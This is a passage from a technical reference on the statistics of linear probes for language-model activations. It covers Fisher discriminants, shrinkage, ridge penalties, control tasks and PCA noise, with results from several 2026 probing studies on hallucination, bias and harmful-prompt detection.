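Here c is the smallest allowed value of Δ. K₀ is the largest allowed ratio of the biggest eigenvalue to the smallest in the correlation matrix, which is the covariance after rescaling every coordinate to unit variance. If K₀ is 1, there are no correlations and the independence rule is optimal. With c = 4, the worst-case error is 6.8% for K₀ = 5 and 24% for K₀ = 30. Bickel and Levina estimated K₀ at about 30 for a set of gene measurements from leukaemia patients. The independence rule was much more accurate than the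 Fisher discriminant on those data.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Both classes are Gaussian and have the same covariance.
- The eigenvalues of Σ stay between two fixed positive limits as d grows.
- The class means have only small values in all but a limited number of coordinates, so researchers can estimate them accurately even when d is much larger than N.

The limit on the eigenvalues is a poor fit for language models. In the middle layer of Pythia-6.9B, for example, one component carries at least 90% of the variance. Dividing by the variance of each coordinate solves the problem if a single huge coordinate is responsible, but not if the dominant axis mixes many coordinates. Bickel and Levina show that the worst-case error of the independence rule also goes to 50% when every pair of coordinates has the same positive correlation. With a correlation of only 0.1 in 4,096 dimensions,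 K₀ is about 456, and for c = 4 the error rate is guaranteed only to be at most 43%, which is little better than chance. This is the worst case over all possible mean differences, and a typical difference would give a lower error rate.

Bickel and Levina's result also depends on their assumption about the means, which keeps the errors in the estimated means small. Fan and Fan showed that without this assumption, the independence rule can be as bad as guessing if it uses all the features, because the errors add up over so many dimensions.

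With enough data, probes that use the correlations between dimensions can outperform those that ignore them. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained probes to detect whether a model's answer to a trivia question was correct. For Gemma-2-2b-it, they had 643,000 training examples, or about 280 per dimension. On validation questions, the Fisher discriminant reached an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.73 for logistic regression and 0.66 for the mean difference. Shrinking the covariance estimate changed almost nothing, which suggests that the estimate was already accurate. Many examples shared a question, but counting only the 20,000 distinct questions still gives nearly nine per dimension and a √(1 − d/N) of 0.94.

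The Fisher discriminant's advantage didn't always carry over to other data. For Qwen2.5-3B, it did far better than the mean difference on the trivia validation questions, but on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure entities, its AUROC was 0.60 and the mean difference's was 0.67. Even a good estimate of Σ on one dataset may not match the covariance of another.

### Few-shot discriminants on embeddings

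Researchers who test methods on very small samples usually draw exactly k examples from each class. Qu (2026), in *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, showed that equal class sizes make some of the seven discriminant methods in the KLPCDA family fail completely. Methods in this family search for useful directions by combining total, between-class and within-class variance, and they use matrices with one row per example instead of one row per dimension.

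In this form, the within-class matrix is computed by subtracting each class's average and dividing by the number of classes, L. With equal class sizes, its eigenvalues can only be 0 or 1/L, whatever the activations are. Qu checked this on a dataset of bank customers' questions with 77 classes and five examples per class. Seventy-seven eigenvalues were 0 and the other 308 were 1/77.

Three of the seven methods then use a pseudo-inverse, which discards the directions with eigenvalue 0, and those directions contain all the differences between the classes. In two of these methods, all the remaining directions rank exactly equal. In the third, the matrix used to rank them is zero. Rounding errors therefore determine the result. When Qu ran the same code with a different number of processor threads, accuracy changed by up to 12 percentage points for the first two methods and by up to 57 for the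 third.

Qu found the same degeneracy in residual-stream activations. It comes from the pseudo-inverse and isn't a general limit on learning from few examples. Adding a small constant to the within-class variances broke the ties, and accuracy no longer depended on the number of threads.

Qu also tested a Fisher discriminant with a shrunken covariance, a remedy that the next section explains, on three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. These are the accuracies on the bank questions for two of them, with five examples per class:

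| Method | BGE-large (1,024 dimensions) | E5-Mistral (4,096 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | 84.6% | 60.2% |
| Logistic regression | 85.4% | 72.0% |
| Fisher discriminant, shrunken covariance | 82.1% | 76.0% |

Across four datasets and four sample sizes, the shrunken discriminant did better than both alternatives in all 16 comparisons on E5-Mistral, but worse than the nearest class mean in all 16 on BGE-large. The number of dimensions doesn't explain the difference, because the shrunken discriminant still did better after Qu projected E5-Mistral's vectors down to 1,024 dimensions.

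So 385 examples in 4,096 dimensions can contain useful information about the covariance matrix Σ, despite Bickel and Levina's result for the unregularised discriminant. A plausible reason is that the axes with the most variance interfere most with a comparison of class means and are also the easiest to detect in a small sample. Qu didn't measure this geometry directly, and E5-Mistral was the only embedding model in the study built from a text-generating language model.

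### Trained probes and Cover's counting result

Logistic regression doesn't compute a covariance matrix, but it also has d weights to learn. If N is at most d and no activation is an exact linear combination of the others, it can fit any labels. Fitting them exactly means finding a w for which w·hᵢ equals 1 for every positive example and −1 for every negative one. This gives N linear equations in d unknowns, which under these conditions have a solution for every labelling.

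Thomas Cover calculated how often random labels are separable when N is larger than d. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), a set of lecture notes, presents the theorem for points in general position, meaning that no d of them are linearly dependent. For a boundary through the origin, the probability of separation equals the probability that N − 1 fair coin flips give at most d − 1 heads, which is exactly one half at N = 2d. In 4,096 dimensions, a boundary exists for about 98% of random labellings of 8,000 points and about 1% of random labellings of 8,400. The city data have 1,116 statements, far fewer than 2d. Real labels are easier to separate than random ones, so they remain separable in even larger samples.

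Logistic regression has no finite best fit when the training data are separable. For each training example, let m be the score multiplied by the label, 1 or −1, so that the example's loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). If every m is positive, doubling w doubles them all and lowers the loss, so the weights can grow forever. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) states Cover's result in these terms. With random labels and large samples, logistic regression almost always has a finite best fit if d/N is below one half and almost never has one if d/N is above it.

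The direction of w still converges. Once the weights are large, the examples with the smallest m account for almost all of the loss. Gradient descent slowly turns w towards the direction that makes the smallest m as large as possible for a given length of w, which is also the direction a linear support vector machine finds. In the toy model with 50 examples per class, all the activations affect this direction about equally. The trained probe therefore has a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the estimated mean difference and contains nearly the same noise.

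The data alone don't determine the direction w. The 1,116 city activations span at most 1,116 dimensions, so we could change w in the other 2,980 without changing any training score. Gradient descent that starts from zero never moves w in those dimensions, because every step adds a combination of training activations. So w stays at zero there because it started at zero, which isn't evidence that the model doesn't use those dimensions.

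Most software adds a penalty on large weights, which guarantees a finite solution. Qu found that leaving the penalty at its default strength lowered logistic regression's accuracy by three to four percentage points.

### Control tasks and their critics

A probe can fit almost any labels, so researchers test it on new text. Its accuracy there can still be misleading if the training and test sentences share words, because the probe may have memorised each word's label. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave each word a fixed random label, such as 3 for every "dog", then trained the same kind of probe on these labels and tested it on new sentences. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If selectivity is low, the probe's accuracy on the real task may come from memorisation.

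Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that researchers measuring how much information activations contain should use the most accurate probe they can find, even if it can also memorise. Voita and Titov proposed measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which accounts for both the probe's accuracy and the effort it needs. Even a selective probe may find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to intervene on the activations.

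Control tasks also don't suit datasets like the city statements. If each test statement is new and its control label is random, memorising the training labels doesn't help, so any probe's control accuracy is about 50% and selectivity is the ordinary accuracy minus 50 points. Random labels are also unrelated to both the concept and its confounds, so a probe that detects only sentence length would easily pass a control task if true statements were longer than false ones.

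Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, add that control tasks address only positive results. They don't help decide whether a probe failed because the information is absent or because the test was too weak.

Random data are still useful for checking a whole procedure. Hai and Li ran their full analysis on pure noise, using a test that should have given false positives 5% of the time. When they treated five cross-validation runs on the same data as independent, the test gave false positives 22% to 37% of the time. Using the standard error for a single run lowered the rate to 7–11% in valid settings. Cross-validation itself had increased the spread of the results, so they widened the standard error by a further 40%, which brought the rate below 5%.

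### When bias probes fail

Hai and Li studied probes for gender, race, religion and age in six language models. When every sentence named a group, as in "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", the probes had an AUROC of 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. They then used 300 sentences, only 30% of which named a group, and labeled the neutral ones at random. The AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

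Most of this drop has nothing to do with how the models represent the attributes. In many of the pairs of sentences that AUROC compares, one or both are neutral. If a share α of sentences names a group and neutral activations lie midway between the two classes, the highest possible AUROC is

α²·Φ(Δ/√2) + 2α(1 − α)·Φ(Δ/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

The three terms cover pairs in which both sentences name a group, only one does, or neither does. With α = 0.3 and very well separated groups, they are 0.09, 0.42 and 0.245, which add up to 0.755. Hai and Li attribute the remaining gap of 0.03 to 0.08 to the limited training data.

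More flexible probes didn't close the gap. Under the assumptions behind the formula, no classifier can exceed this limit. In 72 comparisons on real activations, a support vector machine with a curved boundary had a median AUROC 0.068 lower than the linear probe's, and a small neural network's was 0.015 lower.

If too few sentences name a group, a probe can't distinguish an unbiased model from a biased one. With 300 sentences, this happens when fewer than roughly 5% or 6% of them name the group, however well separated the groups are. Hai and Li recommend reporting a null result in this range as underpowered rather than as evidence that the model is unbiased.

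Pairs of classes with an AUROC of 1.000 can still differ greatly in their separation, Δ. Any Δ above 4 gives an AUROC of at least 0.997, and the estimated separations ranged from about 8 to 40. Δ is therefore more informative, but noise inflates estimates of it made from the training data. In a test with 300 examples in 768 dimensions and no true difference between the classes, the naive estimate of Δ was 3.24. Noise in the two class means alone would produce an estimate of about √(4d/N), or 3.2. A real separation of that size would give an AUROC of 0.99.

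Hai and Li reduced the estimate to 0.50 by splitting the data in half, computing a mean difference from each half, and combining the two as δ̂₁ᵀS₁⁻¹δ̂₂, where S₁ is a shrunken covariance from the first half. The errors in the two mean differences are independent, so they tend to cancel instead of adding up.

These estimates still depend heavily on the sentences used. When Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase their templates, the estimated separations fell by about half or more, although the AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. The neutral sentences also carried a gender signal. Probes trained only on sentences that named a gender could tell stereotypically male occupations from stereotypically female ones in the neutral sentences, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87. This didn't affect the main results because the labels were random, but it could affect an audit of ordinary text, where labels may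 follow the same stereotypes.

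## Shrinkage and ridge penalties

The Fisher discriminant fails on small samples largely because inverting the estimated covariance S magnifies the errors in S. The usual remedy is to pull S towards a simpler matrix before inverting it. A penalty on large weights does something similar for logistic regression. Both methods make the estimate more stable, but they also change which direction it estimates. Worked numbers without a named source are calculations made for this reference.

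### Stein's result

Shrinkage began with means. In 1956, Charles Stein proved that in three or more dimensions the plain average isn't the best estimate of a mean, because another estimator has a lower expected squared error whatever the true mean is. Suppose an estimate x has Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each of its d coordinates. The version that James and Stein published in 1961 multiplies x by

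1 − (d − 2)σ²/‖x‖²

Shrinkage works because noise makes the estimate too long. In the running example (d = 4,096, a true length of 8 and 50 examples per class), the shrinkage factor is about 0.28. It shortens δ̂ from 15.1 to 4.2 and lowers the expected squared error from 164 to 46. That is only modestly better than guessing that the class means don't differ, which gives an error of 64.

Multiplying a vector by one positive number doesn't change its direction, so the shortened δ̂ is still 58 degrees from δ. As a probe, it ranks examples exactly as before, and rescaling it to a fixed length for steering undoes the shrinkage. To improve the direction, we would have to shrink some coordinates more than others, or shrink towards a vector other than zero. Either choice needs an assumption about where δ is likely to point.

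### Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage

Shrinking a covariance matrix does change the direction of the discriminant. The most common method comes from Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf, who published it in 2004. It replaces S with

Σ̂ = (1 − α)·S + α·m·I

Here I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), m = tr(S)/d is the average estimated variance per dimension, and the intensity α runs from 0 to 1. Each eigenvalue s of S becomes (1 − α)s + αm, so eigenvalues below m rise and those above m fall, while the eigenvectors and the total variance stay the same. Any α above 0 makes the matrix invertible.

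Ledoit and Wolf choose α to minimise the expected squared error summed over all the entries of the matrix. The best value is

α = E‖S − Σ‖² / E‖S − m·I‖²

where E is the expected value and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The numerator is the sampling noise in S, and the denominator is the distance from S to the target. We can compute the distance directly. To estimate the noise, Ledoit and Wolf use the fact that S is an average of N matrices, one per example. The average squared distance of these matrices from S, divided by N, estimates the noise in S.

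For Gaussian data, the best intensity depends on only three numbers, one of which is the participation ratio PR:

α ≈ (PR + 1) / (PR + 1 + N·(1 − PR/d))

| Participation ratio (d = 4,096) | 100 examples | 1,116 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 400 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 1.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |

The method therefore shrinks heavily when the variance is spread over many dimensions, and very little when a few axes carry most of it.

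The two-axis example from the previous section, with variances of 16 and 1, shows what shrinkage does to a discriminant. With 20 examples, the best shrinkage intensity is about 0.2. The average variance is 8.5, so if S were exactly right, shrinkage would change the variances to 14.5 and 2.5. The discriminant would move from (0.125, 2) to (0.14, 0.8). Its angle from the mean difference would fall from 41 to 35 degrees, and its accuracy from 85% to 83%.

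Shrinkage helps by reducing the effect of sampling error in the covariance estimate S, so it can only lose accuracy when S is exact. With two examples per dimension and equal true variances, a shrinkage intensity of 0.2 reduces the largest weight from about 12 times its correct value to 3.7 times.

### From the mean difference to the discriminant and beyond

Ridge regularisation gives the same set of directions as Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. Suppose we want a probe w with a fixed gap between the class means, w·δ = 1. Among all such probes, we look for the one that minimises

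wᵀΣw + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the variance of the scores within a class. The second is a penalty on long weight vectors, and it has the same effect as adding independent noise of variance λ to every coordinate of the activations. Setting the derivative to zero under the constraint gives

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

Dividing the Ledoit–Wolf matrix by 1 − α gives S + λI, where λ = αm/(1 − α). When the shrinkage intensity α is one half, λ equals the average variance m.

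Along each eigenvector of Σ, the component of w(λ) is the component of δ divided by (s + λ), where s is the variance along that eigenvector. If λ is much larger than every s, all the components are divided by nearly the same number, so w(λ) points nearly along the mean difference. As λ falls, the eigenvectors with high variance contribute less to w(λ) relative to those with low variance. If Σ is invertible, w(λ) is the Fisher discriminant at λ = 0.

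*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses this family to compare directions for reading a concept with directions for steering. It expresses λ in units of the average within-class variance per dimension, because the effect of a raw value depends on the model. That average is about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B-it, so a raw λ of 1 is about 100 times the average variance in Llama and a negligible fraction of it in Gemma.

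When there are fewer examples than dimensions, S has zero variance in many directions, so the limit as λ approaches zero is different. Suppose δ̂ is (2, 2, 1) and S has variances of 16, 1 and 0 along the three axes.

| Estimate | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| λ = 100 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| λ = 1 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.9998 |
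| Pseudo-inverse | 0.06 | 0.998 | 0 |

Every vector in the table has length 1. On the third axis, the component of δ̂ is divided by λ alone, so it outgrows the others as λ shrinks. As Sadeghi and Becker point out, the limit is the part of δ̂ outside the span of the within-class deviations, which is not the Fisher discriminant. The pseudo-inverse discards exactly this part.

This limiting direction is perpendicular to every training example's deviation from its class mean, so all the positive training examples get exactly the same score, and so do all the negative ones. Statisticians call this data piling. New examples also deviate in other directions, so their scores spread out.

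How much of δ̂ remains in this limit depends on the number of examples. If all the variances were equal, the 1,116 city statements would leave 73% of the squared length of δ̂ outside the span, and the limit would have a cosine of 0.85 with δ̂. As N approaches d, almost nothing is left outside the span and the direction becomes useless, so a λ close to zero isn't a neutral default.

The direction of w in ridge logistic regression changes with the penalty in a similar way. The method minimises the logistic loss plus a penalty on the squared length of w. Most software sets the penalty through a number C, with smaller values giving a stronger penalty. When the penalty is very strong, w stays near zero, where every example of a class affects it equally, so w points along the mean difference. When the penalty is very weak, the direction of w approaches that of logistic regression without a penalty.

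### Shrinkage and hallucination probes

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) compared several of these estimates on real activations. They used three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three datasets that contain both factual and hallucinated texts: TruthfulQA with 4,135 examples, FaithDial with 5,848 and HaluEval-Dialogue with 20,000. The models read these texts instead of writing their own. The probes used the last token's activation at the best layer for each model and dataset. The table gives averages over the nine pairs of model and dataset.

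| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.834 |
| Mean difference plus four further directions | 0.891 |
| Fisher discriminant with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a strong ridge penalty | 0.952 |
| Whitening, then ridge logistic regression | 0.790 |

The shrunken discriminant closes 73% of the gap between the mean difference and ridge logistic regression, so a stabilised covariance estimate contains a lot of useful information, even with only about one training example per dimension on TruthfulQA and FaithDial. Lee and colleagues conclude that the apparent complexity of the signal mostly reflects the difficulty of estimating a covariance, not non-linear structure. However, the gap could not have been evidence of non-linearity, because all three methods are linear probes with a single direction each.

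Better evidence for linearity comes from a neural network with 256 hidden units, whose AUROC was within 0.002 of ridge logistic regression's in all nine cases. Lee and colleagues also report that the 20 largest covariance eigenvalues of the two classes have correlations above 0.96. This is weak evidence that the classes have the same covariance, because any two lists sorted from largest to smallest tend to correlate, and the comparison ignores the eigenvectors' directions.

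The benefit of the penalty itself is somewhat uncertain. Logistic regression without a penalty scored 0.928 in one of Lee and colleagues' experiments and 0.950 in another. On instruction-tuned versions of the models, they varied only the penalty's strength, and making it 1,000 times stronger than the default raised the average score from 0.935 to 0.957.

Whitening multiplies the activations by S to the power −½, which gives every direction the same estimated variance. A strong ridge penalty applied afterwards pulls the probe towards the mean difference of the whitened activations. In the original coordinates, this is S⁻¹δ̂, the unregularised Fisher discriminant, which is a very noisy estimate, so the penalty makes the probe more vulnerable to noise. Without whitening, the same penalty pulls the probe towards δ̂, the most stable estimate.

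When Lee and colleagues projected the mean difference out of the activations, the AUROC fell to 0.499. They take this as confirmation that detection requires the mean difference. However, linear probes would fail this test for almost any concept. Once the two class means in the training data coincide, no flat boundary can separate the classes, because the means would have to lie on opposite sides of it. Logistic regression then fits best with all its weights at zero. The result would be the same for a concept that a model spread over 100 separate directions, since the mean difference is the sum of its parts along all of them.

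The rest of the activation can still improve classification when combined with the mean difference. In the two-axis example, the mean difference alone classifies 69% of new examples correctly, and the coordinate perpendicular to it classifies 50%, no better than guessing. Together they reach 85%, because the perpendicular coordinate measures noise that also affects the mean difference, and the discriminant subtracts that noise. This is probably why AUROC in the real activations rises from 0.834 to 0.952 when probes use all the dimensions.

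Lee and colleagues also projected activations onto a small set of directions before training a probe. They chose the directions either by greatest variance or by partial least squares, which picks directions that vary with the labels, starting with the mean difference. In one experiment, on TruthfulQA with five directions, the directions of greatest variance gave 0.795 and partial least squares gave 0.926. In another, over all three datasets, 100 directions of greatest variance gave 0.929 and five partial least squares directions gave 0.941.

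The large gap in the first experiment is mostly due to the small number of directions. With 100 axes of greatest variance, the AUROC on TruthfulQA alone was 0.925, almost the same as with five partial least squares directions. Ridge logistic regression on all the dimensions did better than both methods when there was plenty of data, but three partial least squares directions did better than ridge with 200 or fewer training examples.

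The mean differences are specific to each dataset. Their cosines averaged about 0.12 in absolute value between datasets, but 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA with no question categories in common. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the direction from prewritten answers had an AUROC of only 0.477 on answers the model wrote itself. A high AUROC on prewritten text therefore doesn't establish that the direction tracks hallucination in general.

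### Shrinkage with more and less data

If shrinkage helps by correcting errors in S, its benefit should disappear with enough data. Bhandari and colleagues had between 280 and 600 training examples per dimension in their three models, and they found no benefit from either Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage or an intensity tuned on validation data. This fits the formula for α, which gives a best intensity below 0.001 for their Gemma data if the participation ratio is 400.

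However, a gap between linear and non-linear probes remained. On test questions from the dataset used for training, a neural network had a higher AUROC than the Fisher discriminant for Gemma-2-2b-it (0.76 vs. 0.71), Llama-3.2-3B (0.69 vs. 0.61) and Qwen2.5-3B (0.73 vs. 0.63). Poor covariance estimates can't explain this gap, which seems to contradict Lee and colleagues.

A difference between the two tasks may explain this. Bhandari and colleagues appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer, and the probe had to judge whether that word was right. Suppose a model represents the answer's correctness along one direction and the appended word along another. The examples with the right word and those with the wrong word then have the same average activation, so a linear probe does no better than chance, while a neural network probe can combine the two directions. A linear probe succeeds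 on this task only to the extent that the model has already compared the word with the answer. The neural network's advantage could therefore come from the labels, so it doesn't show that truth itself has a non-linear representation.

In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one truthfulness probe per layer and looked for the best way to combine the 28 to 64 scores, a much smaller space than the activations themselves occupy. They tried the full range of weightings from the Fisher discriminant to the mean difference. Across six models and three datasets, the average AUROC was 0.896 with Fisher weights and 0.897 with a plain average of the scores. Both did better than the single layer that looked best in training, which had 0.875.

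They then estimated the weights from one sixteenth of the training data. Without shrinkage, the Fisher weights did worse than the plain average in all 18 cases, by 0.002 to 0.092. The gap was largest for Qwen2.5-32B, where they estimated 2,080 covariance entries from about 75 examples of the smaller class. With the best shrinkage intensity, the weights were again about as good as the plain average, and at most 0.006 better. The best intensities ranged from 0.15 to 1 with all the data and from 0.55 to 1 with one sixteenth of it.

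Guo and colleagues picked each of these intensities on the held-out data, so the results are an upper limit on what shrinkage could achieve. Even so, with all the data, shrinkage beat the plain average by a mean of only 0.002. The scores from different layers overlap so much that more careful weighting can add little. There may be more to gain from weighting raw activations carefully, as there was for Lee and colleagues.

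Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) applied shrinkage to full activations in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*. Their system, HERALD, detects harmful prompts by computing a Fisher discriminant at every layer and tracking how a prompt's score changes with depth. They tried four ways of inverting the covariance. The results below are F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms and have a maximum of 100.

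| Covariance estimate | Full data, Llama-3.1-8B | 100 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unregularised | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Variances only, no correlations | 85.2 | 78.3 |
| Fixed ridge, λ = 0.01 | 86.0 | 81.7 |
| Ledoit–Wolf | 86.3 | 79.6 |

The unregularised inverse fails badly even with the full training set of more than 10,000 examples. That is enough data for a noisy but usable discriminant, so sampling noise probably can't explain the whole failure. Numerical problems with directions of almost zero variance are another possible cause. Using the covariance gains little here, since the mean difference scored 85.8 with the full data, only half a point below Ledoit–Wolf.

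With 100 examples, the fixed ridge beats Ledoit–Wolf by about two points, although Mohammad and Bayazıt say Ledoit–Wolf is particularly advantageous for small samples. Part of this difference could be chance, as each result averages only three runs. But Ledoit–Wolf also isn't guaranteed to find the best penalty for a classifier. It minimises the error in the covariance matrix, and that error depends mostly on the axes with large variance. The discriminant uses the inverse of the matrix, where the axes with small variance matter most.

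A single dominant axis makes this mismatch worse. Suppose one axis carries 90% of the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally. With 1,116 examples, Ledoit–Wolf sets α to about 0.002, since one axis is easy to estimate. Complete shrinkage would be best for the other axes, because their variances are equal. With α this small, the discriminant stays close to the small-λ limit, where most of its weight lies outside the span of the training data.

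Mohammad and Bayazıt also found that the directions were stable, with average cosines above 0.97 between discriminants from five random selections of 80% of the data. Any two such selections share about 80% of their examples, so even mean differences that were pure noise would have a cosine of about 0.8. A cosine of 0.97 between two mean differences would imply that each has a cosine of about 0.92 with the true direction.

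### What the penalty assumes

Researchers usually choose the λ that gives the best accuracy or AUROC on held-out data. That choice also fixes the direction, even when accuracy barely depends on λ. Suppose the class means differ by 4 on each of two axes with variances of 4 and 1. With unlimited data, the mean difference has an AUROC of 0.994 and the Fisher discriminant has 0.999, but the two directions are 31 degrees apart. On a test set of a few hundred examples, a difference of 0.005 can easily be due to chance. Two researchers with the same model and training data could therefore choose quite different directions.

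This matters little for a classifier, but a lot if someone reads the vector as a description of the model. Lee and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA with two of their directions. Over the range of strengths they tested, the mean-difference direction changed the share of questions answered correctly by 5.8 percentage points. The ridge direction, the more accurate probe, changed it by only half a point, less than the variation among ten random directions. This was a pilot with one model and one dataset.

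Shrinking S towards m·I also assumes that all directions in activation space are equally variable unless the data show otherwise. Activations are known to violate this assumption, which also depends on the choice of coordinates. Lee and colleagues first divided each activation coordinate by its standard deviation. In the original coordinates, their mean difference is therefore close to Bickel and Levina's independence rule, which divides each coordinate of δ̂ by its variance. Two papers can both report a mean difference, or the same shrinkage method, but pull their estimates towards different vectors because they scaled the activations differently.

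A dominant axis also makes λ harder to interpret. In the example with 90% of the variance on one axis, a λ equal to the average variance is ten times the variance on each of the other axes. The correlations among those axes then have little influence, and the result is roughly the mean difference with the dominant axis removed. That may be a sensible estimate, but it uses much less of the covariance than a reader would expect from a shrinkage intensity of one half.

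Shrinkage can also make a wrong direction look more reliable. Stronger shrinkage usually raises the agreement between split halves, because the estimates from both halves move towards a target that doesn't depend on the errors in S. This agreement reflects the remaining noise but not the bias that the target introduces. λ is therefore worth reporting relative to the average variance, along with the cosines of the chosen direction with the mean difference and with the directions at neighbouring values of λ.

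### Changes of style

A direction tuned for accuracy on one dataset may depend on that dataset's covariance and transfer poorly to text whose covariance differs. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested how well probes for medical correctness work when the writing style changes. They took 500 exam questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite each question-answer pair as textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and a colloquial message. For four models with between two and eight billion parameters, they trained probes on 400 of the questions in textbook style and tested them on the other 100 in every style.

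Ridge logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.775 on textbook prose, about 0.02 better than the mean difference. In the other styles, AUROC fell by an average of 0.095 for logistic regression and 0.075 for the mean difference. Clinical notes, which are full of abbreviations and sentence fragments, were the hardest style in every model. The mean difference beat logistic regression on them in all four models, by an average of 0.070. An earlier version of the test, which included rewrites of the training questions, gave a gap of about 0.059.

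Mishra and colleagues suggest that the ridge penalty made the probe depend too heavily on the textbook style, but it seems more likely that the penalty was too weak, because a stronger one would have moved the probe towards the mean difference. They used the default strength, which is 1,000 times weaker than the one Lee and colleagues preferred, although the effect of a given strength also depends on the scale of the activations. With only 800 training examples in 2,304 to 4,096 dimensions, a weakly penalised probe can fit patterns specific to textbook prose.

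More varied training data also helped. A probe trained on an equal mix of all four styles gained an average of 0.061 on the three non-textbook styles and lost at most 0.033 on textbook prose.

The mean difference doesn't always keep its advantage when the data change. When Bhandari and colleagues tested their probes on two new question sets, the mean difference did better than the Fisher discriminant on both in Qwen2.5-3B, but worse on both in the other two models. Their discriminants were trained on far more data, so they contained less sampling noise, and the mean difference gained less of an advantage from not requiring a covariance estimate.

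## Projection onto fewer dimensions

Projection keeps a few directions in the activations and sets everything else to zero, whereas shrinkage keeps every dimension but gives some less influence. Projection removes noise, but it also removes any part of the true mean difference outside the kept directions, and more data won't recover it. Worked numbers without a named source were calculated for this report.

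### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to choose the directions. Baron (2026), in *Random matrix theory*, describes it as a repeated search:

1. Subtract the average activation from every example.
2. Find the direction of length 1 along which the examples vary most.
3. Subtract from every example its part along that direction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on what remains.

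This search finds the eigenvectors of the sample covariance S in order of their eigenvalues, so software computes them all at once. To reduce the data to k dimensions, researchers keep each example's scores along the top k components.

### Why the components are noisy

The components are computed from S, so its sampling errors affect them too. With too few examples, the eigenvalues of S are too spread out and its eigenvectors point in the wrong directions. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) calls the second problem eigenvector inconsistency and suggests that it is the least recognised difficulty of PCA in high dimensions.

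Statisticians study it with the spiked model, in which only one direction stands out. Each example is

x = z·v + noise

where v is the true direction, z is a random number with variance β, and the noise has variance σ² in every dimension. The true covariance is σ²I + βvvᵀ, so the variance is σ² + β along v and σ² in every other direction.

Suppose there are N examples in d dimensions, both large, and γ = d/N. If β/σ² is at most √γ, the first component of the sample has a cosine of about zero with v. Above that threshold,

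cos² ≈ (1 − γσ⁴/β²) / (1 + γσ²/β)

The threshold is called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) credits versions of the overlap formula to Paul, to Nadler, and to Johnstone and Lu.

The denominator arises because, in a finite sample, z has a small chance correlation with every noise coordinate, which tilts the first component slightly towards each of them. Together, these tilts add about γσ²/β to the squared length of the component for every unit along v. The numerator reflects competition from directions that contain only noise but happen to vary a lot in this sample.

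For example, take 4,096 dimensions and a spike of five times the noise variance. PCA needs more than 4,096/25, or about 164, examples to detect the spike at all. With 500 examples, γ is 8.19 and

cos² ≈ (1 − 8.19/25) / (1 + 8.19/5) = 0.67/2.64 = 0.25

The first component therefore has a cosine of about 0.50 with the true direction, an error of 60 degrees.

A difference δ between two class means can produce such a spike. If the classes have equal size, the difference adds a variance of ‖δ‖²/4 along δ, so β = 5σ² corresponds to means about 4.5 noise standard deviations apart. The last column of the table gives the cosine obtained by using the labels to compute the mean difference from the same examples.

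| Examples in total | First component, cosine with v | Sample variance along it (true variance along v is 6) | Mean difference, cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0 | 55 | 0.33 |
| 200 | 0.19 | 31 | 0.44 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 15.8 | 0.62 |
| 1,116 | 0.70 | 10.4 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 0.91 | 7.0 | 0.93 |

In this model, the squared cosine of the mean difference is 1/(1 + γσ²/β), the same expression with a numerator of 1. Not using the labels therefore multiplies the squared cosine by 1 − γσ⁴/β². This factor also creates the threshold, which the mean difference doesn't have.

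The first component's sample variance is largest when its direction is least accurate. With 100 examples, its sample variance is 55, nine times the true variance along v, even though the component is nearly orthogonal to v. Bandeira and colleagues point out that shrinkage can correct such inflated variances, but that it is unclear how to improve the direction itself without prior knowledge about it.

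Real activations don't have equal noise in every dimension, so these numbers are only a guide. A very dominant axis is easy to find. If one axis holds 90% of the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally, the axis estimated from 100 examples has a cosine above 0.99 with the true one. Later components are less reliable, partly because their variances are similar. With true variances of 10 and 9 along two axes and 500 examples, the estimated first axis is off by more than 20 degrees about 40% of the time, even if there are no other dimensions.

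### When projection improves a mean difference

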